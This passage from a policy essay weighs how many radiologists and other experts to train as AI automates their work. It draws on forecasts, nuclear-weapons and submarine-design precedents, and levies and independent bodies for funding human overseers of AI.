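Planners should give the most weight to evidence from routine work. One useful measure is the number of AI errors that experts catch but an AI checker misses. Hospitals could measure this by having radiologists audit a random sample of AI readings without seeing the checker's results. If the radiologists find almost no additional errors for several years, including in unusual patients, there is a good case for training fewer of them. Hospitals could also measure how much expert time each case takes, because AI that performs well in a trial may save little time in a busy department.

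Legal permission is another signal, because payment rules can protect radiologists' jobs however good the software is. When a regulator lets AI complete a task alone, planners should review how many trainees to admit right away, not at the next scheduled review.

Vacancies, pay and waiting lists show whether there are enough experts now, but not whether there will be enough in ten years. They are also hard to interpret. Dutch planners ask experts to estimate how much care patients need but don't get. *Ten years of health workforce planning in the Netherlands* (Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden, 2012) reports that these estimates are subjective because they draw mostly on the experts' own experience and only partly on vacancies and waiting lists.

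Forecasts of automation can prompt a closer look at how many students to admit, but they change too quickly to set the number by themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, first expected superintelligence in 2027, but by September 2025 he had moved his median date to 2029, according to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median date for AI replacing human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November he expected superintelligence in 2027 again. These revisions were reasonable responses to new evidence, but a medical school that changed its intake with each one would have reversed its decisions before any of the affected students had qualified.

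A forecast that combines many people's predictions should be steadier than one person's. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes a site that combines forecasts for selected occupations. Planners could act on such a forecast if it moved in the same direction for two or three years and was consistent with the evidence from hospitals.

Limiting how much a profession can change its intake each year would reduce the damage from a false signal that automation is near. Suppose a profession that trains 30 people a year can cut its intake by at most 10% a year. After five years of cuts, it will have trained 39 fewer people than usual, compared with 150 fewer if it had closed all its places. If AI does take over the work, the profession will have trained 111 people unnecessarily. The limit is probably still worthwhile if a shortage would do more harm than a surplus.

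An annual review makes sense because medical schools admit one class a year. More frequent reviews can't change a class that has already started, though they could help trainees who are about to choose a specialty. With reviews only every three years, up to three classes may start on an outdated assumption. In this profession, three classes are 90 people, or 9% of the stock. Planners could check the main signals every year and rebuild the full model every three years, as the Dutch do.

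Somebody must also have the authority to act on a review. According to Van Greuningen and colleagues, the Dutch government left planning to the professions in 1992. Many professions decided to train more people, but the government did not raise the limit on medical students, and by the late 1990s there were signs of a coming shortage.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Nobody can verify that the chance of low demand is 35%, and forecasters have a poor recent record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one in 2026. Todd found that most forecasts had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, though company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters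 were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment. A planner who now expects faster AI progress may therefore be wrong to assume that jobs will disappear equally quickly.

Planners don't need exact probabilities, however. If a shortage is three times as bad as a surplus of the same size, 1,300 is the best plan whenever the chance of high demand is above 25%, so planners who put that chance at 30% and those who put it at 50% should choose the same number. If they became much more confident in AI and gave low demand a 60% chance and the other two outcomes 20% each, they should still plan for 1,000 experts, even though they would think the profession will probably need only 400.

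Choosing a number is harder when a small change in probability or cost would change which plan is best. In the example, training 400 is best if a shortage costs half as much as a surplus, but training 1,000 is best if it costs 0.54 times as much or more. Nobody can measure the costs that precisely. In such cases the plans have similar average costs, so planners should choose the one that is easier to reverse.

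### Who pays if there are too many experts?

The newsvendor rule adds up costs but ignores who bears them. Patients gain most from having spare experts, but if demand is low, the surplus experts lose the years they spent training and may be left with large debts. A ministry that counts only its own spending might put the cost of a surplus expert at 0.3, although the trainee loses the other 0.7. It would then plan for 1,300 experts, the same number as a ministry with a good branching system, but leave its trainees to bear the rest of the cost.

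Trainees can't knowingly accept this risk unless they have heard about it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5% of American workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030. More than half of Anthropic staff expect this of their own jobs. The American workers may be right, since their jobs differ from those at an AI company. But medical schools could at least show applicants the range of forecasts and explain what would happen to trainees if demand fell.

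If a government wants extra experts as insurance for patients, it has good reason to share the cost. In the example, a plan for 1,300 experts produces an average surplus of 420, and a plan for 1,000 produces one of 210. Paying each surplus expert $200,000 towards debts and retraining would cost an average of $84 million under the larger plan, twice as much as under the smaller one. The payments would also make the ministry count the trainees' losses when it decides how many people to train.

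Surplus experts may also lobby for work. Radiologists with too little to do could campaign for a law requiring a person to read every scan, claiming that it would protect patients. If the law kept 300 of them in work at the average American radiologist's pay of $571,000, hospitals would spend $171 million a year on reviews that might prevent few errors. Governments could give such laws an expiry date and renew them only if audits showed that the reviews caught enough errors. When experts are scarce, they may instead resist new training places to protect their high pay. The health insurers on the Dutch planning body counterbalance both pressures.

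### Should the money go to AI safety instead?

If superintelligence arrives in 2027, someone who started medical school in 2026 will not qualify in time to oversee it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless AI companies slow down (Patel, 2026). Someone who agrees could argue that a dollar spent on making AI safe now is worth far more than a dollar spent training a radiologist for 2036.

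This is a strong argument for spending more on AI safety, but not for taking the money from doctors' training. A one-in-three chance that training will be useless lowers its expected value by only a third. Cutting training would also save little money in the first year, when Christiano thinks the danger could arise, because the government would still have to pay for everyone who had already started. The case for moving money is stronger when a government is deciding whether to double the intake, because it has not yet committed the extra money.

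*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a good plan must work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Ord likewise wants some people to prepare for AI arriving within a year or two and others to work on projects whose benefits come after 2040. For oversight, this could mean spending on AI safety and teaching experienced radiologists or biologists to test AI systems, which can help within months, while still admitting students who will qualify in ten years.

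Success in AI safety could increase the need for experts. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow development of their most advanced systems. If governments and companies agreed, automation would come later, and society would need more of the people who started training in 2026.

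## How can expertise be kept when the market stops paying for it?

If a shortage of experts would do more harm than a surplus, a government may want more experts than employers will pay for. Somebody then has to pay to train the extra people and keep them in practice. The United States has done this for nuclear weapons designers, and Britain and the United States have each had to decide whether to do it for submarine designers.

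### Why employers pay for too little expertise

In the earlier example, a radiologist who checks AI readings costs $300,000 a year and prevents $750,000 of harm. Most of that harm would fall on patients. If the hospital bears only a fifth of it, for instance through compensation claims, the checks save it $150,000. The hospital then has no financial reason to employ the radiologist, although society would gain $450,000.

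Training is also a poor investment for a single employer. A hospital pays for years of supervision, and the new radiologist can then leave for a competitor. Trainees earn more after training, but as Ide explains, they can't borrow against their skills because a lender can't seize them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* adds that a firm may not notice it has lost skills until something goes wrong.

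These problems need different solutions. If hospitals won't pay for checks, a training subsidy only produces radiologists without work. Making hospitals liable for more of the harm would help, and in this example the checks pay for themselves once the hospital bears 40% of that harm. A training subsidy makes sense if employers would rather hire trained experts than train their own. If no employer has a commercial reason to use a skill, the government has to buy the work itself.

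### Nuclear weapons design without nuclear tests

According to McNamara, who studied the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the US government cancelled all orders for new nuclear weapons in June 1992, and Congress suspended nuclear testing that September. The country still had thousands of ageing warheads. In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a programme called Stockpile Stewardship, which keeps them reliable without test explosions. Scientists instead use computer models and other experiments to predict how a weapon will behave as its parts age.

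Designers hired after 1992 have never seen a test of their own work. They can compare their models with records of about 1,000 earlier tests, but the records are incomplete. By 2000 only about 50 Americans both knew how to make a nuclear weapon and remembered the last-minute adjustments that had made some of the tests work. For several years the laboratories had made little effort to recruit successors or pass on what these people knew. A designer who was 35 at the last test turned 65 in 2022, so the two generations had at most about 30 years to work together.

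The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories must report to the president every year on whether the weapons are safe, secure and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2012). Schwitters wrote in 2018 that the stockpile still met its requirements. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the laboratories are judging their own work and nobody has exploded a weapon to check.

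Nuclear warhead manufacturing is a skill that the government stopped paying for. TIME reports that the United States stopped building warheads after the Soviet Union collapsed and let a highly skilled workforce dwindle. The government has since spent about $5 billion on overhauling old facilities. Under President Biden, it gave Los Alamos $4.6 billion in one year, 130% more than five years earlier, which implies an earlier budget of about $2 billion. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* describes an effort to rebuild production abilities that had largely disappeared. Some of the government's spending would have gone to new buildings and machines even if the workers had stayed.

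The budgets cover far more than keeping designers in practice, so the cost of that alone can't be worked out from them. Still, they show that a government will pay heavily for skills it considers vital to national security. Hospitals and courts would need many more experts to oversee AI and are unlikely to get as much money for each one.

### Submarine designers in Britain and the United States

Britain let much of its ability to design nuclear submarines lapse before it ordered the Astute class in 1997. RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011), a review commissioned by the defence ministry, says that almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had kept some people working on surface ships, but these were much simpler than nuclear submarines. By 2009 the Astute contract was £1.35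 billion, or 53%, over its original price, and the first boat was 57 months late.

Barrow's older drawings contained little detail, because experienced workers knew how to build what they showed. Many of those workers had left. New design software eventually produced drawings with step-by-step instructions, but the remaining workers were not used to following them. Many suppliers had also left the industry, so parts the designers had planned to reuse were no longer available.

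In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers helped with the work, around a dozen of them at Barrow. Britain could recover the skill this way because another country had kept it. If hospitals everywhere stopped training people to read scans without AI, no country would have radiologists with that skill to lend.

The gap between designs caused only part of the overrun. The shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years, and the ministry gave responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine. The new software also raised costs, though both sides had expected it to save money.

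RAND earlier estimated that Britain could keep a core of about 200 submarine designers, engineers and draughtsmen between projects for perhaps £15 million a year, or £150 million over ten years. Such a team would have paid for itself if it had prevented more than a ninth of Astute's cost overrun. It would still have had to grow to about 750 people at the busiest stage of a new design, but it would already have included the senior designers, who take 10 to 15 years to develop.

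The United States faced its own gap a few years later. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, found that keeping spare designers was cheaper than letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later. The cheapest plan kept at least 800 designers and engineers at Electric Boat and 1,050 at the other submarine yard, Newport News, including those needed for work already under way. These numbers change by a few hundred if the next design starts earlier or needs more work.

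Spare designers also need useful work. They could improve the current submarine or design boats that the navy might never build. Schank and colleagues doubted that this would maintain skills as well as a real project, and preferred to start the next design five years early and spread it over 20 years instead of 15. The yards would then have needed no spare designers, though parts of the design might have been out of date by the time the first boat was launched. Hospitals could similarly spread audits of AI readings evenly over several years, so that the same radiologists always have real cases to check.

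### What old computer systems show about written records

In April 2020 a surge of unemployment claims strained New Jersey's old computer systems, and the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The state had too few people who could safely change the programs it still used.

A program's code is an unusually good record because it specifies exactly what the computer will do, but it may not explain why. A strange-looking rule could be a mistake, or another system could depend on it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* cites a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI on their own large projects. They complained that the AI missed unwritten requirements, such as compatibility with older versions. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, and it can now help a newcomer understand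 old code quickly. But if nobody wrote down the reason for a rule, neither a person nor an AI may be able to work it out from the code alone.

Weapons laboratories, shipyards and state governments all found it easier to keep records than to retain people. The records were most useful to people who had done the work themselves or had learned from someone who had. Hospitals could make their records more useful by saving the scans that AI misread, along with biopsy results and radiologists' reasons for disagreeing with the AI. Trainees could then practise on real errors long after new ones had become rare. Such a collection would cost little, but hospitals would need to start it while they still have radiologists who can explain their decisions.

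### What could a government pay for?

Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists and AI reads 10 million scans a year. Suppose also that a radiologist costs $300,000 a year for 1,500 hours of work, or $200 an hour, and that a trainee costs $150,000 a year, including supervision. The table compares five things the government could buy, once each is fully running.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Time until it helps |
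|---|---|---|
| 30 new specialist trainees a year, for five years each | $22.5 million | 5 years |
| 75 hours a year of practice without AI for all 1,000 radiologists | $15 million | Immediate |
| A reserve of 300 retired or part-time radiologists, each practising 150 hours a year | $9 million | Weeks |
| 30 people a year on a two-year course in checking one kind of scan | $9 million | 2 years |
| 30 doctors a year from other specialties, retrained for two years on full pay | $18 million | 2 years |

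Paying for training posts takes the longest to help, but it is the only measure that adds fully trained specialists at the start of their careers. The usual precedent is Medicare's funding for medical residents in the United States. But English hospital trusts turn down some training posts, which suggests that a partial subsidy may not be enough.

Practice without AI can also serve as an audit if the AI reads the same scans and the radiologists can't see its answers, because every disagreement is a possible error to investigate. At six minutes a scan, 1,000 radiologists practising for 75 hours each could read 750,000 scans, which is more than the 600,000 readings needed for the earlier audit of 50 groups of patients every quarter. Pilots set a precedent by practising flying by hand, but nobody knows how many hours of practice without AI a radiologist needs.

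A reserve is the quickest way to get more people. If a fault forced hospitals to switch off their AI, 300 reservists working full time could read 4.5 million scans in a year, almost half the total. Armed forces keep reserves for similar reasons and pay reservists to train before an emergency, whereas New Jersey asked for help only after its systems were under strain. If members stay for ten years, a reserve of 300 loses 30 a year, so all 30 radiologists who leave the profession each year would have to join to replace them. In practice the reserve would be smaller, and 150 hours of practice might not be enough to maintain its members' skills.

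Shorter courses suit narrow, stable work. Someone could learn to check chest X-rays for a few common diseases without learning all of radiology, but they might miss a disease the course left out. Nurse anesthetists are a partial precedent, and they often work under a physician. People trained to check one kind of scan would probably also need a specialist to ask.

Retraining works best when the two jobs are similar. Oil companies could hire mechanical engineers when they ran short of petroleum engineers, but designers of surface ships could not easily take over design of the Astute submarine. A cardiologist who already reads heart scans might quickly learn to check AI readings of them. But this would leave the cardiologist less time for patients, so retraining may only move the shortage to another specialty.

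The government could pay for any of these measures with a levy on the use of AI. A levy of $2.25 per AI reading would cover the training posts, and $7.35 would cover all five measures. Britain has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of their pay bill since 2017. As firms replace staff with AI, a levy on pay raises less money, while a levy on AI readings raises more. The government could refund employers that train enough people, so that the cost falls on those that only hire people trained elsewhere.

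A levy could also discourage hospitals from using AI that helps patients, though $2.25 is small if each reading saves a radiologist several minutes. It would be harder to apply to work with no obvious unit to charge for. An AI might draft a contract in one step or in a hundred, and the number of steps is a poor guide to how much checking the contract needs. Levies may therefore be easiest to start in medicine, where hospitals already record and bill for each scan.

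### What do AI laboratories pay for?

AI laboratories already spend a lot on expertise, but mostly on people who have finished training. The recruiting company Mercor supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers (PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*).

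Mercor's contractors help create test tasks and scoring guides, and use the guides to grade AI's attempts at work such as drafting a legal brief, as Angelo reports in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (2026). The company says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, pays them an average of $86 an hour and pays out about $2 million a day. At those rates, it pays for about 8.5 million hours of work a year, equivalent to about 5,700 people working 1,500 hours each, or all 30,000 contractors working about 280 hours each.

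Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls this gig work a clear example of new work created by AI. The high hourly pay may give people a reason to become experts, but it probably doesn't solve the market failure, because Mercor's projects last weeks or months and a student can't plan a decade of training around them. The contractors are also helping to build AI that may reduce demand for their profession.

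The contracts may still help preserve existing expertise. A retired lawyer who grades AI briefs for 280 hours a year gets almost twice as much practice as a radiologist in the reserve described above, and learns what AI's mistakes look like. But grading with a scoring guide gives less practice at deciding what a good answer should contain, unless the grader also writes the guide. Grading also takes time that experienced lawyers could spend teaching junior ones.

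Some AI companies fund research training, mainly in their own field. Google's charitable arm is providing $13 million for its PhD fellowship programme, which has 148 new fellows in 2026 (Yeh, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*, 2026). That is about $88,000 each if all the money goes to the new fellows. The fellows work in AI and computer science (Rojas, *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*, 2026), so some may become good at testing AI systems, but the programme does not train radiologists, lawyers or civil engineers.

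Mathematics comes closer to an exception. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that funds research, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts. It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error that the other two had inherited, and it revised 14 others, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026). Only about 42% of the main results came with material that a computer could check, so mathematicians still had many to examine.

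OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged $5 million, though Anthropic's share is partly computing power and access to Claude. The grants pay for activities such as workshops and conferences, which can help mathematicians understand AI proofs but do not give anyone a long-term training post. If the whole $15 million were cash, it could instead support 75 postdocs for five years each, at the $40,000 a year that one worried mathematician said a postdoc costs.

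### Can overseers be independent of the companies that pay them?

A company that pays its overseers can influence them without asking anyone to lie. It can choose reviewers likely to be sympathetic, give them a narrow task, or decline to renew a critic's contract. Hourly contractors have little protection against this, because the company decides what they grade and what happens to the results. Even the assessors who now work inside AI companies depend on those companies for access and for permission to publish some of their findings.

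Simons manages the grants for mathematicians, which puts some distance between them and the laboratories. But Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links OpenAI's pledge to criticism from mathematicians, and a company that gives money to calm its critics may stop once the criticism ends. Mathematicians with free access to a laboratory's models could also become reluctant to lose it. Funding promised for ten years would be safer than a yearly gift and would last long enough to train someone.

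Britain's submarine programme shows the risk of leaving oversight to the company doing the work. RAND reports that the defence ministry had 50 people at the Barrow shipyard during the previous programme but only four during the early years of the Astute programme. The ministry believed that a contract with a maximum price would protect it from overruns. The extent of the problems did not emerge until 2002, when the project was more than three years late. The ministry then had to add about £430 million to the contract and later raised its staff at the yard to more than 30. A government that relies on AI companies to pay for any harm they cause could likewise have to cover losses too large for the companies.

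The US Navy employs some submarine experts to check that designs meet safety and performance standards. Schank and colleagues recommended spending $30–35 million a year to keep enough of them at one research centre during the gap between designs. Governments could fund AI overseers similarly, through a levy that companies must pay whatever the overseers conclude. A public body would choose the overseers and decide what to publish, but it would have to compete with the laboratories for staff. A lawyer paid $400 an hour for 1,500 hours a year would earn $600,000, far more than most governments pay. The public body might do better to train its own people and require them to stay for several years.
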